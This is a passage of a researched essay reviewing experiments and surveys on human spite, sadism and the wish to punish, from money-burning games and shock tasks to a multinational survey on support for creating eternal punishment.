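Envy could explain this. Suppose a player with £6 spends £1, at the highest price, to burn £4 of a favoured player's £11. He ends up with £5 and the favoured player with £7, so he is poorer, but the gap between them has shrunk from £5 to £2. One common model of envy subtracts from a person's own money some multiple *a* of the amount by which he is behind. Counting only these two players, his position is worth 6 − 5*a* before burning and 5 − 2*a* afterwards, so he gains if *a* is more than one third. At the lowest price, burning the same £4 costs him 8p, so he gains if *a* is more than about 0.02.

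A sadist might make the same choice. If he gets *b* pounds' worth of satisfaction from every pound that the other player loses, he burns at the highest price whenever *b* is more than a quarter, so the burning alone doesn't distinguish the two men. The choice of victims points to envy or a sense of fairness, because a sadist has no obvious reason to target the richest players. Most players burned at least as much of the richest player's money as of the second richest's, and at least as much of the second richest's as of the third's. In a follow-up experiment by Zizzo, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, almost half of the players burned money and about three in four again followed this pattern.

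Abbink and Sadrieh therefore designed a game without the unfair gifts for *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008). Forty students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. After each round, they could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings. In the open version, the partner could see how much the student had destroyed. In the hidden version, chance also destroyed some money, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was to blame. Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Those who expected to be poorer than their partners didn't destroy noticeably more.

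Destruction in this game was free, so the results don't show that anyone would make a sacrifice to do harm. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had players pay for it. Two players started with the same amount of money and played once, and each could pay to destroy some of the other's money. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these games by Jeon and Mago (2026), the damage was five times the cost, and 25.8% of players destroyed money when the loss could be blamed on chance, compared with 10% when it couldn't.

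A version with £10 each, in which a player can pay £1 to destroy £5, has these outcomes:

| | The stranger leaves your money alone | The stranger destroys £5 of yours |
|---|---|---|
| **You leave the stranger's money alone** | You £10, stranger £10 | You £5, stranger £9 |
| **You destroy £5 of the stranger's** | You £9, stranger £5 | You £4, stranger £4 |

If you expect the stranger to leave you alone, envy gives you no reason to attack, because you're already level. You might still attack to get ahead, but that isn't the same as wanting the stranger to suffer. If you expect the stranger to attack, you will finish £4 behind if you do nothing and level if you attack too, so an envious player with *a* above a quarter will pay the £1. Equal starting money therefore doesn't rule out envy among players who expect to be attacked. Jeon and Mago report that 56.3% of those who destroyed money in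 the hidden version, and 85.7% in the open version, expected the other player to do it to them.

### Fear, boredom and the experimenter

The simplest way to remove fear of attack as a motive is to let only one player do damage. Jeon and Mago describe four experiments of this kind. In one by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to hit back. When both players had this power, 77.8% used it, but nobody did when only one had it. Simunovic and colleagues found that about half of their participants struck first when both sides could, compared with 4% when only one could. The attack rate was 15.5% in a one-sided game by Kessler and colleagues and 11% in another by Chowdhury and colleagues, though destruction was free in the latter.

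These figures are much lower than the average for the whole field. Across 95 studies with 24,086 participants, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, found that people destroyed money in about 30% of the decisions in which they could. The rate varied widely by type of game, from 14% in cooperation games with rounds of punishment to 60% in games where players take turns to steal from each other. Publication bias doesn't seem to have inflated the average, since published studies reported, if anything, slightly less destruction than unpublished ones. But in most of these games, people may have acted out of fear, revenge or a grievance about fairness, so the 0–15% from the one-sided games is a better guide to how often people harm others for its own sake.

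Some of that remainder may come from boredom. Participants who have nothing to do except destroy someone's money may do it just to do something. According to Jeon and Mago, Müller and colleagues found that destruction fell significantly when players had another activity, and fell almost to zero when the instructions presented the money as the group's common property. But Karakostas and colleagues mention an experiment in which Sadrieh and Schröder tried to control for this urge to do something and still found some destruction.

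People may also destroy money because they think the experimenter wants them to. Vorlaufer's study of 480 people in rural Namibia makes this less plausible as a general explanation. When participants had to tell the experimenter their decision in person, 15.8% destroyed money. When they were anonymous to each other but not to the experimenter, and didn't have to tell him in person, 29.8% did. If they had been trying to please him, we would expect more of them to destroy money when they had to tell him in person. However, Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed more when an authority openly pushed them to.

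The wording also matters a great deal. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, people burned more when they were richer than the victim than when they were poorer, the reverse of what envy predicts. But the pattern reversed when the experimenters described equivalent choices as creating money instead of destroying it. A settled wish to see others worse off shouldn't depend on the wording. Many people in these games probably have no firm preference about the stranger and decide what to do from whatever cues they have.

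Being in a group can be one of those cues. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer and colleagues (2024) ran destruction games with more than 10,000 people, including nationally representative samples of adults. Destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group, which Jeon and Mago attribute mainly to diffused responsibility. An earlier experiment they describe, with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, found that participants were more than twice as likely to copy destructive classmates when the victim belonged to the Roma minority. The discrimination almost disappeared when their peers were peaceful. These group results are more worrying than the low figures for people acting alone, because people with power over others rarely act alone.

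A few people will apparently destroy a stranger's money without envy, fear or any hope of gain. But they learn little or nothing about how the stranger feels, and may just want to frustrate somebody or have an effect on the world. Jeon and Mago report that 16% of those who destroyed money in another Namibian experiment, run by Prediger and colleagues, also gave more than the typical participant in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Some people may just like to influence what happens to others, whether they help or harm them.

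### Sparing a stranger pain

Molly Crockett and colleagues (2014) used painful electric shocks instead of lost money. In their task, described in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, one person, the decider, makes a series of choices between different amounts of money and different numbers of shocks. The decider always gets the money, but the shocks go to the decider in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, which psychologists call hyperaltruism.

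Other experimenters have replicated the effect, but not consistently. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* used imaginary shocks and money. Participants chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of the choices that affected a stranger and 37% of those that affected only themselves. They treated the stranger better than themselves, but still chose the extra money and shocks in slightly more than half of the choices that affected the stranger. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) found that the effect practically disappeared when people were trying to avoid losing money rather than gain it. It returned after they received oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain. The same paper cites studies in which people were less willing to harm themselves for another's benefit than for their own.

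Most people can be hyperaltruists even though many burn each other's money, partly because the two kinds of game measure different things. A 10% minority of money-burners is also compatible with a majority who hate causing pain. And the shock task can't identify a sadist, because the option with more shocks also pays more. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, which used the task to study drugs, describes every trial as a choice between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. Offered £10 with five shocks for the stranger or £12 with ten, a sadist takes the £12, and so does someone who only wants the extra £2. To separate them, an experimenter would have to offer less money with more shocks and see whether anybody took it.

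### Evolutionary accounts of cruelty

In *Cruelty's Rewards* (2006), which Buckels and colleagues cite, the psychologist Victor Nell proposed an explanation for why people enjoy hurting strangers who pose no threat. He traced cruelty back to predation. Hunting is dangerous and exhausting, so animals that found the struggle, blood and death of their prey exciting would have had a reason to keep hunting. On Nell's account, human ancestors inherited this excitement when they became hunters. About 1.5 million years ago, they began to inflict pain on one another as well, because doing so helped them gain and keep power.

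The journal published Nell's article with replies, in which several commentators doubted the link to hunting. Michael Potegal thought cruelty was rooted in fights over dominance between members of the same species, which animals can also find rewarding. George Ainslie wanted to separate the thrill of the hunt (a lion presumably doesn't care whether a zebra is in pain) from the enjoyment of a victim's suffering, which he considered the real puzzle.

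Both accounts are hard to test, since we can't tell from fossils what anyone enjoyed. The bug-grinding results fit both. Money games fit the dominance account a little better, because people still attack each other when there is no blood and there are no cries. If rivalry causes cruelty, cruelty should be more common where people have to compete for scarce resources, and Prediger and colleagues found this pattern among herders in southern Namibia. In areas with poor grazing, 40% paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23.3% in better areas. The gap remained among herders who didn't expect an attack themselves, at 22% and 7%. But the herders weren't randomly assigned to their land, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

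On both accounts, cruelty is useful for gaining power, but cruel people could still want others' pain for its own sake. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, yet people who use contraception still want sex. Similarly, a taste for others' pain could have evolved because it helped our ancestors dominate their rivals.

### From small harms to large ones

None of these experiments clearly passes all four tests for an intrinsic preference. Some students were willing to do the work of counting letters to hurt an innocent person, but they were few and the link with sadism was weak. Chester and colleagues provide the best evidence that some people care whether the victim feels the harm. One-sided money games are best at ruling out other gains, but they don't show that anyone wanted the victim to suffer.

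Hardly anyone has tested whether people who wish to harm others for no gain would endorse that wish on reflection. In an experiment by Blackwell and Diamond, described by Jeon and Mago, 22% of participants destroyed money under ordinary conditions, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. If a hug can remove the wish, people probably wouldn't defend it for a thousand years.

Althaus's argument also depends on people continuing to want more suffering after they have caused some. The little evidence on this is mixed. In the hidden version of Abbink and Sadrieh's game, students faced the same partner for eight rounds, and destruction showed no downward trend. But some of the students at the coffee grinder stopped after one or two bugs, although a third was available. Participants could also do only limited harm to another person. They could destroy some of the person's money, play a loud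 noise for five seconds or, in Crockett's task, accept payment for giving the person painful electric shocks. Plenty of people who would do one of these things to a stranger would be appalled by torture.

The experiments also can't rule out that some people want others to suffer extremely. If one person in a thousand did, a study of 71 students would have only about a 7% chance of including one. A study of 10,000 people would include about ten, but if the worst they could do was make someone lose a little money, they would look just like the participants who were bored.

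## Experiments on the wish to punish

Few people will hurt a stranger who has done them no harm and poses no threat, but many more will hurt someone who has behaved badly, often believing it's right. If they want wrongdoers to suffer for the sake of the suffering itself, then many ordinary people share one of the wishes that worry Althaus. But they may only want what the suffering brings about. For example, a judge who jails thieves only to deter other thieves would have no reason to jail them if better locks prevented theft just as well.

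Philosophers have long disagreed about what punishment is for. Immanuel Kant held that it should match the offender's "internal wickedness" and must never serve merely as a means to some other good. Jeremy Bentham thought its main purpose was to prevent crime. Psychologists have tried to find out which view ordinary people are closer to.

### Sentencing imaginary criminals

Asking people why they punish doesn't work well, because they tend to agree with every respectable reason. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) instead gave Princeton students short descriptions of crimes and varied the details. Someone who wants to deter crime should punish more harshly when a crime is hard to detect or the sentence will get a lot of publicity. For example, if a fraud brings in $1,000 and the police catch half of all fraudsters, the fine has to exceed $2,000 to make fraud unprofitable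 on average. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed $10,000. Someone who wants to give offenders what they deserve should ignore detection and publicity, and consider how serious the crime was and whether the offender had a good excuse.

In the first study, 336 students sentenced an offender who had, for example, embezzled money or dumped toxic waste for profit. In another version, the offender had embezzled either to help underpaid overseas workers or to pay off gambling debts. On a seven-point scale of severity, the average punishment was 4.1 in the less blameworthy cases and 5.4 in the worse ones. Making the crime hard to detect or the sentence widely publicised raised the average by about a tenth of a point, which could easily have been chance. A second study of 329 students, with sharper contrasts, gave the same result. The milder offender got three or four weeks in jail and the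 worse one got a year, regardless of how likely the police were to catch such offenders.

The effect of seriousness could also reflect a wish to deter crime, since anyone with that aim will care more about preventing toxic dumping than embezzlement. The students' indifference to detection seems more informative, but they were also indifferent to it when asked to deter. Carlsmith and colleagues explained deterrence theory to 96 of the students, including the point about crimes that are hard to detect, and asked them to sentence the offender again as a deterrence theorist would. The students raised the average punishment from 3.8 to 4.8, but they did so whether or not the crime was hard to detect. Their earlier indifference therefore can't show that they weren't trying to deter. The better evidence is that the same students, when asked for the sentence the offender deserved, chose almost exactly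 what they had chosen at first (3.7 instead of 3.8).

Other experiments point the same way. In Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, participants gave harsher sentences for more serious offences, but not when the offender was more likely to reoffend. Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, studied which information people consider when they choose a sentence. According to Science News' *Why people punish*, the mock jurors overwhelmingly appeared to want retribution, though many people say they believe in punishing only to deter. "People don't seem to know why they punish," Carlsmith told the magazine. He later found, in *On Justifying Punishment* (2008), that nationally representative samples supported laws based on deterrence in the abstract but rejected their consequences. Supporters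 of the death penalty also went on supporting it after researchers gave them strong evidence that it doesn't deter.

So people mostly seem to sentence according to what they think the offender deserves, whatever reasons they give. But a student gives up nothing by sentencing an imaginary embezzler. He may also think that victims are legally owed a prison term, without wanting anyone to be miserable.

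### Punishment that the offender never notices

People who punish only to deter shouldn't pay for a punishment that nobody will ever hear about. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) offered such a punishment to 111 young men in Zurich. Each man entrusted five Swiss francs to a stranger, the trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by a number from two to six. The trustee then returned half of the multiplied sum, a quarter of it or nothing. The man then received another five francs and could spend as much of it as he liked on punishing the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every ten the man spent.

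Sometimes the trustee would get a letter telling him about the punishment. In the hidden condition he would never find out, because he didn't know how much money he would have had without it. The men had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

The men still punished in secret, and they spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing fair ones. They took less money away when a computer had decided what the trustee returned, so envy of richer players doesn't fully explain the punishment. They spent even more when the trustee would learn of the punishment. On a common measure of effect size, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large, the effect of the trustee's unfairness on spending was 0.74 when the punishment was hidden and 0.99 when it was open.

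Crockett and colleagues call this a preference for pure retribution, and they define retribution as wanting people who break norms to suffer. But a trustee who never learns that he has lost a few francs hardly suffers from losing them. The men evidently wanted him to end up with less. Because the trustee never learns of the punishment, the hidden condition rules out other gains about as well as an experiment can, but it also can't show whether the punishers cared what he felt. The open condition doesn't settle this either, because the men may have spent more there to teach the trustee a lesson or to make him feel bad, as Crockett and colleagues acknowledge.

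The men's stated motives were a poor guide to how they punished. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence at 3.06 as a motive and retribution at only 1.75. Men who said they wanted to deter spent more on punishment when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42). But the men's ratings of retribution were almost unrelated to how much they punished in secret (0.02). They may not have known their motives or wanted to admit them, so surveys could miss a good deal of retributive feeling.

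The men punished a trustee less when he had cheated a bystander than when he had cheated them, though some still punished him secretly. Researchers at New York University found instead that, for non-violent offences, participants were more likely to punish as third parties than as victims, according to PsyPost's *Compensation and punishment* (2014). The disagreement matters because most people have only a few personal enemies, while someone who wants to punish wrongs done to others will always find more offenders.

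A few of the men also paid to take money from trustees who had returned half, which economists call antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found it much more often in some societies than in others. In games with several rounds, people may punish a cooperator to get even for an earlier punishment, but the men in Zurich met each trustee only once. They spent about as much in secret as openly, so Crockett and colleagues suspected that they wanted to harm fair players rather than send them a message. Envy could also explain it, since the trustee usually ended up richer. This behaviour belongs with burning a stranger's money, because it's hard to see what the trustee had done to deserve it.

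### Suffering or understanding

People may want an offender to understand what he did, even if this will change nobody's behaviour. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, tested this against the idea that seeing him suffer is enough, even by bad luck. In their experiment the offender suffered either through the participant's revenge or through fate, and he either did or didn't signal that he understood why. They then measured how readily aggressive words came to the participant's mind, on the theory that such words come less readily once someone has got what he wanted. The results favoured the first idea, since participants seemed most satisfied when they had decided to take revenge and the offender understood why. Gollwitzer and colleagues later tricked students into thinking that a fellow student had treated them unfairly. According to Jarrett (2011), in *What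 makes revenge sweet?*, revenge satisfied these students only when the offender understood.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether people would give up some punishment to get their reason across. They paired strangers online to do 50 small, tedious tasks for equal pay. One partner assigned 40 or 45 of the tasks to the other, who then had a chance to cut the first partner's surprise bonus of $1. He could leave it alone, take 50 cents or take 90 cents, all at no cost to himself. A partner who lost 90 cents would never know it. A partner who lost 50 cents got a message, and its content varied between groups. In all, 805 people on the losing end of the division chose as follows:

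| What the partner learned if he lost 50 cents | Took nothing | Took 50 cents | Took 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| That he had lost it | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| That he had lost it, and why | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| That he had lost it, why, and who decided | 32% | 34% | 34% |

When the smaller cut came with a message telling the partner about the loss, people who wanted the partner to feel it had a reason to switch to that cut. But 26% chose it, compared with 20% without the message, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the message also gave the reason for the loss, 41% chose the smaller cut, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents. Molnar and colleagues conclude that there is very little evidence that people wish merely to inflict suffering, and that hoping to improve the partner's future behaviour doesn't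 explain the result.

But losing half of an unexpected dollar barely hurts, so this was a weak test of whether people want offenders to suffer. An accusation of unfairness may well hurt more than the loss. Molnar and colleagues consider this possibility and still conclude that people care about the offender's beliefs for their own sake.

A later experiment gave more support to the idea that suffering matters by itself. In *A Painful Message* (2022), 514 US adults read about criminal cases in which the offender either had or hadn't suffered from his punishment, and either did or didn't understand that he had done wrong. Participants were more satisfied with the sentence, and less punitive, if he had suffered or if he understood his wrongdoing. Evidence of both had no greater effect than evidence of one.

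If suffering and understanding really are substitutes, many retributive people, unlike sadists, would accept something other than suffering. An offender who sincerely admits he was wrong would give them much of what they want without suffering. This works less well when the "offender" doesn't think he did anything wrong, as with a heretic, who would have to recant to satisfy a fanatic in this way.

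### Whether deserved suffering is enough

Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, believes that most of us, after serious reflection, would want a guilty man to suffer even if it did no good. He asks us to imagine a rapist whom an accident has left harmless and who has inherited so much money that he'll never need to rob anyone. Moore expects us to want him really punished even if we could pretend to punish him without anyone ever finding out.

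Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, put a similar case to 881 people online. The offender got ten years in prison. A head injury had made him harmless, and the sentence would deter nobody. Some participants read that he had written apologies to his victim and asked to work for an organisation that helps abused women, while others read that he had done neither. The versions also differed in whether he had felt very happy, very unhappy or neither while in prison. Participants then rated how fully justice had been done, from 0 to 10.

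The prisoner's unhappiness and remorse both raised the ratings, but remorse raised them more. A very unhappy prisoner scored about 0.6 points higher than a very happy one, while a remorseful prisoner scored about 1.2 points higher than an unrepentant one. The average rating was 6.27 for a happy, remorseful prisoner and 5.61 for an unhappy, unrepentant one. Bauer and Poama suggest that remorse may have mattered more partly because it took up more of the text.

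They also asked people directly what punishment is for, and the answers depended on the question. When people named the most important aim in their own words, only 12% mentioned suffering, while 35% mentioned deterrence and 32% rehabilitation. When they ranked five aims, 24% put giving offenders what they deserve first. But when asked whether people who commit crimes deserve to suffer even if their suffering benefits nobody, 70% answered above the midpoint of the scale.

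These answers are bad for Moore, who needs most people to see deserved suffering as sufficient for justice. They are less reassuring about Althaus's worry, which only requires that people want suffering when it has no other use, even if it isn't their favourite aim of punishment. The question that 70% answered favourably comes closest to testing this, but it is ambiguous. Bauer and Poama point out that some people may have thought it was about whether offenders may suffer when we have other grounds for punishing them. It's also easy to agree that someone deserves to suffer without being willing to give anything up to make it happen.

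### How revenge feels

People who take revenge don't reliably enjoy it. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert found in 2008 that avengers may feel worse than they expect to. Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge generally has a low chance of satisfying the avenger. *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* used an indirect measure of feeling and found a brief positive reaction when people blasted noise at someone who had provoked them, but only among those who wanted revenge. In a second experiment, people reacted even more positively when they punished nobody.

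*When does revenge taste sweet?*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes studies by Gollwitzer and Bushman in which participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood. They apparently wanted justice, and any satisfaction came afterwards. A definition of sadism based on pleasure would exclude such people. They may also be harder to discourage than people who seek revenge only because they expect to enjoy it, who might stop after finding that they don't. Someone who sees punishment as a duty can carry on with it even though he hates it.

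### How the urge might have evolved

Suppose a herder has a cow worth 10, and avenging its theft would cost him 15. If he never expects to meet the thief again, revenge can only add to his losses, so a herder who calculates will let the matter drop. Thieves who know this will take the cow. A herder who wants thieves to suffer, however much he loses by it, is a much worse target. If thieves recognise him, they'll leave his cow alone and he will rarely have to take revenge. A wish for revenge can therefore protect people because they don't calculate each time whether revenge is worthwhile.

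This could explain anger on one's own behalf, but people also punish wrongs done to others. In a small community, someone who cheats your neighbour may well cheat you too, and Krasnow and colleagues (2016) argue that punishing wrongs done to others also began as self-defence. When participants in their experiments didn't know how someone would treat them, they inferred from his mistreatment of others that he would mistreat them too, and these inferences predicted whether they punished him. When they did know how he treated them, their punishment depended on that knowledge.

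Another possibility is that punishers gained simply because cheats ended up worse off. Crockett and colleagues point out that in most evolutionary models, punishment works by leaving uncooperative individuals with fewer descendants. Nobody has to learn a lesson, so secret punishment works as well as open punishment.

The psychologist Michael McCullough concludes in *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015) that "revenge wants deterrence". That may explain why the urge exists, but an avenger needn't have deterrence in mind. The herder's anger protects him only if he'd act on it even when deterrence is no longer possible, so a wish to punish only as a means of deterrence would work less well. The men in Zurich who paid to punish in secret behaved as this account predicts. A defender of McCullough could reply that people didn't evolve in laboratories, so they may act from a deterrent instinct even when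 an experimenter assures them that no one will ever know. This would explain the behaviour, but it wouldn't mean that they had a further goal, such as protecting themselves, that could be met without punishing anyone.

The origin of the wish to punish could also affect whether people keep it. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher, suggested that the belief that suffering is good in itself would lose credibility if it turned out to be a by-product of evolution. People who accept this argument might give up the wish. But many people know that evolution explains their love for their children and don't love them any less, and no experiment has tested whether the wish to punish is different.

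### Limits of proportion, duration and number

Unlike sadism, the ordinary wish for retribution is satisfied by a limited amount of punishment. In Carlsmith and colleagues' studies, students thought three or four weeks in jail was enough for one embezzler. Someone who wants a thief to serve a month gains nothing from a second month, and probably thinks it unjust. He wouldn't want that thief to suffer more even if he had a million times the resources.

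But proportionality limits only how much each offender suffers, not how many offenders there are. A single star might support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. If one in every billion of them deserved one day of punishment, a perfectly proportionate ruler would impose 10<sup>16</sup> days in total, or about 27 trillion years.

Someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer would presumably prefer that they had done nothing wrong. A sadist who runs out of victims has a reason to create more, but someone who wants murderers to suffer has no reason to want more murders. The number of wrongdoers therefore limits how much suffering he'll cause, as long as he doesn't define wrongdoing so broadly that he can find it everywhere or mistake innocent people for wrongdoers. In Molnar and colleagues' experiment, some people could only choose between assigning 40 and 45 of the 50 tasks to their partners. Their partners didn't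 know that they had no fair option, and two thirds of the partners cut the assigner's bonus.

We know very little about how people would behave with more than one offender. Each man in Zurich made decisions about dozens of trustees, but only one decision, picked at random, counted for money, so nobody paid for more than one punishment. Compassion may restrain people. In *Compassion for one reduces punishment for another*, participants who had seen someone cheat punished him less if they felt compassion for another person who was suffering. But this depended on the suffering person being nearby, and a ruler can easily avoid such people.

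The limit on severity can also fail. When the Princeton students tried to think like deterrence theorists, they punished more harshly than they thought the offender deserved. A government that talks about deterrence might therefore get support for punishments that its citizens would otherwise find excessive. Some people also seem to think there is no limit to the suffering a person can deserve. Bauer and Poama quote Moore, who imagines having murdered his girlfriend and writes that he "could not imagine any suffering" that would be more than he deserved. He is expressing guilt, but someone who believed this of other murderers would have no reason to stop at any particular punishment.

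None of these experiments tested whether people would want a punishment to last longer than a natural lifetime. The longest sentence the Princeton students could choose was life in prison, which today ends when the prisoner dies. A ruler who could keep prisoners alive indefinitely would have to decide whether a natural lifetime of punishment was long enough, and many religious believers already accept that some punishment should never end.

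## Surveys of sadism and of support for eternal punishment

Researchers can't let people sentence someone to suffer for longer than a lifetime, but they can ask people in a survey whether they would want to. Surveys can also reach tens of thousands of people, so they are more likely to include the one person in a thousand who wants something terrible. Their main weakness is that a person can endorse eternal torture by clicking a button, with no consequences.

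### How questionnaires measure sadism

A sadism questionnaire is a list of statements that people rate, usually from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers add up the ratings and treat people with high totals as more sadistic. One popular list, the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, has ten statements. Buckels and colleagues used it to score the students they offered the coffee grinder to. The Swaddle's *Why sadism is not the dark violent trait we think it is* prints the list, which begins with "I enjoy seeing people hurt."

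Another questionnaire, the Short Dark Tetrad, measures sadism alongside the other three dark traits, with seven statements for each. *Screening for Dark Personalities* reports that its developers first gave 48 statements to 868 people online. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements that the same people tend to agree with. The sadism statements formed their own group, so sadism probably isn't just another name for psychopathy. But factor analysis doesn't show why people agreed with the statements.

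Buhler thinks some of the statements don't capture sadism. Besides the one about exciting fist-fights, he objects to "I have humiliated others to keep them in line", from the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale. A sergeant who cares only about discipline could agree with that. *Principal Components Analysis of the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale* (Jobe, Lee and colleagues, 2018) unexpectedly found a second component in the answers to this scale. This means its ten statements don't all measure the same thing, as we'd expect if some are about pain and others about control.

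Buhler accepts other statements as solid signs of sadism, such as "I have hurt people for my own enjoyment". His list may be a little too broad. It includes "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", which sounds more like a sign of a bad temper, and "I have hurt people because I could", which a bully who enjoys power might also say.

A third questionnaire, the ASP-8, is a short form of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality. It has no statements about people deserving to suffer, so a retributive person is less likely to be classed as a sadist on it than on some other questionnaires.

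### How many people say they want others to suffer

Some of the largest samples come from research on the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly at others' expense. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have rated a list of 16 statements designed to measure it. In *What is malevolence?*, David Althaus, Clare Harris and a co-author report how many gave the darker answers to individual statements:

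| Statement | Darker answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of joining them in hell | Agree or strongly agree | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two | Agree or strongly agree | 21.1% |
| "Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable" | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.8% |
| "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.4% |

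These percentages are not adjusted to make the samples representative. The last two statements measure callousness rather than a wish for suffering, since a surgeon might get used to causing pain without wanting to cause it.

The first statement is the most interesting, because it mentions a downside and makes clear that the victims suffer. Althaus, Harris and their co-author take the responses to it as a sign that a worryingly large minority have sadistic preferences towards at least some people. They accept that perhaps 4% of respondents weren't sincere, but think people have more reason to hide such a wish than to invent one.

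But "some people" could mean anyone. A sadist would agree with the statement, and so might a woman thinking of the man who murdered her sister. Her preference would be retributive and probably limited to that man. Saying that one would go to hell for it doesn't test the preference well either, because atheists don't expect to go there and many believers will treat "I'd go to hell for it" as a figure of speech.

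In a 2021 German household survey, about 12% of respondents chose one of the top three points on a seven-point scale for "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong," a statement closer to actual behaviour than the one about hell. That is fewer than the 16.7% who said they would accept damnation to make someone suffer. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that agreement with the statement about hell often reflects anger that people don't act on.

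All of these questionnaires depend on people being honest about themselves. *What is malevolence?* points out that intelligent people who want a powerful job can easily give answers that make them seem harmless, and that many people also deceive themselves. Questionnaires are therefore least useful for identifying the people who worry Althaus most.

### A survey about creating hell

None of the statements so far specifies an amount of suffering, so someone who wants his old boss to suffer may be thinking of a bad week. Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, asked about the most extreme case, eternal punishment. They write that they had originally found the idea of people using technology to punish their enemies forever extremely far-fetched.

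They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Most people in the British and Chinese samples were atheists or agnostics. Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- **Create hell:** if hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish "all evil people with extreme suffering forever".
- **Want a system:** the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
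- **Would create a system:** the participant would personally create such a system if he or she could.

Agreement with these statements is hard to interpret by itself, because someone who thinks nobody deserves unbearable pain could still agree that people who deserve it should get it. The researchers therefore also asked how long the most evil people should experience extreme, unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever". Participants also used a slider to show what proportion of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever.

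The main results count only people who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and put the slider at 1% or more. The researchers call them "consistent and concerning". The table compares this combined rule with simple agreement:

| | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Met the combined rule: US, UK, Pakistan | Met the combined rule: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
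| Create hell | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Want a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures cover only the 1,084 people who passed the researchers' quality checks. More than half thought that at least 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves unbearable pain forever. A quarter put the figure at 7% or more.

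People who scored higher on the ASP-8 were somewhat more likely to want hell created, with a correlation of 0.25. This means roughly 6% (the correlation squared) of the variation in wanting hell created goes with variation in ASP-8 scores, so sadism can't be the main reason people in this survey wanted a hell.

The correlations with fanaticism were a little higher, at 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was for the statement that society should always uphold the participant's own core beliefs, even if others disagree (0.37). The next highest were for claiming to do more for one's religion than any other follower (0.34) and for believing that some sources are always correct and nobody should ever doubt them (0.32). This fits Althaus's suspicion that fanatics may be an even bigger worry than sadists. However, some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and they would raise all of these correlations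 without being fanatical or cruel.

### What the combined rule screens out

Suppose that someone wants to get paid as quickly as possible and clicks at random. We can work out how often he would end up among the "consistent and concerning":

1. Three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement, so he agrees that we should create hell 3/7 of the time, or about 43%.
2. "Forever" is one of eleven options, so he chooses it 1/11 of the time. He does both about 3.9% of the time.
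3. He almost always leaves the slider somewhere above zero. If it has 101 positions, he picks 1% or more 100/101 of the time, and the result is still about 3.9%.

**3/7 × 1/11 × 100/101 ≈ 3.9%**

If everyone had clicked at random, only about 4% would have met the combined rule, so random clicking can't explain rates of 11–14%, let alone 19–25%. It could explain much of the simple agreement in the four non-Western samples, because it would produce 43% agreement, which isn't far below the 51–57% observed.

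A lazy participant might instead choose the last option every time. He would strongly agree that we should create hell, choose "Forever" and drag the slider to 100%, so the combined rule would count him. But earlier in the survey he had to say what proportion of people deserve extremely happy lives. If he dragged that slider to the end too, his two answers would add up to 200%. The researchers excluded everyone whose answers added up to more than 110%, leaving a margin for poor arithmetic. This check would exclude him, but not someone who agreed with every statement and moved the sliders only a little.

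The slider excludes different people than the other two questions do, as the Pakistani sample shows. In that sample, 51% agreed that we should create hell, 25% agreed and also chose "Forever", and only 10.5% met all three conditions. Random clicking can't explain the drop from 25% to 10.5%, because people who click at random hardly ever leave the slider below 1%. Most of those excluded at the last step must have said that less than 1% of humanity deserves eternal pain.

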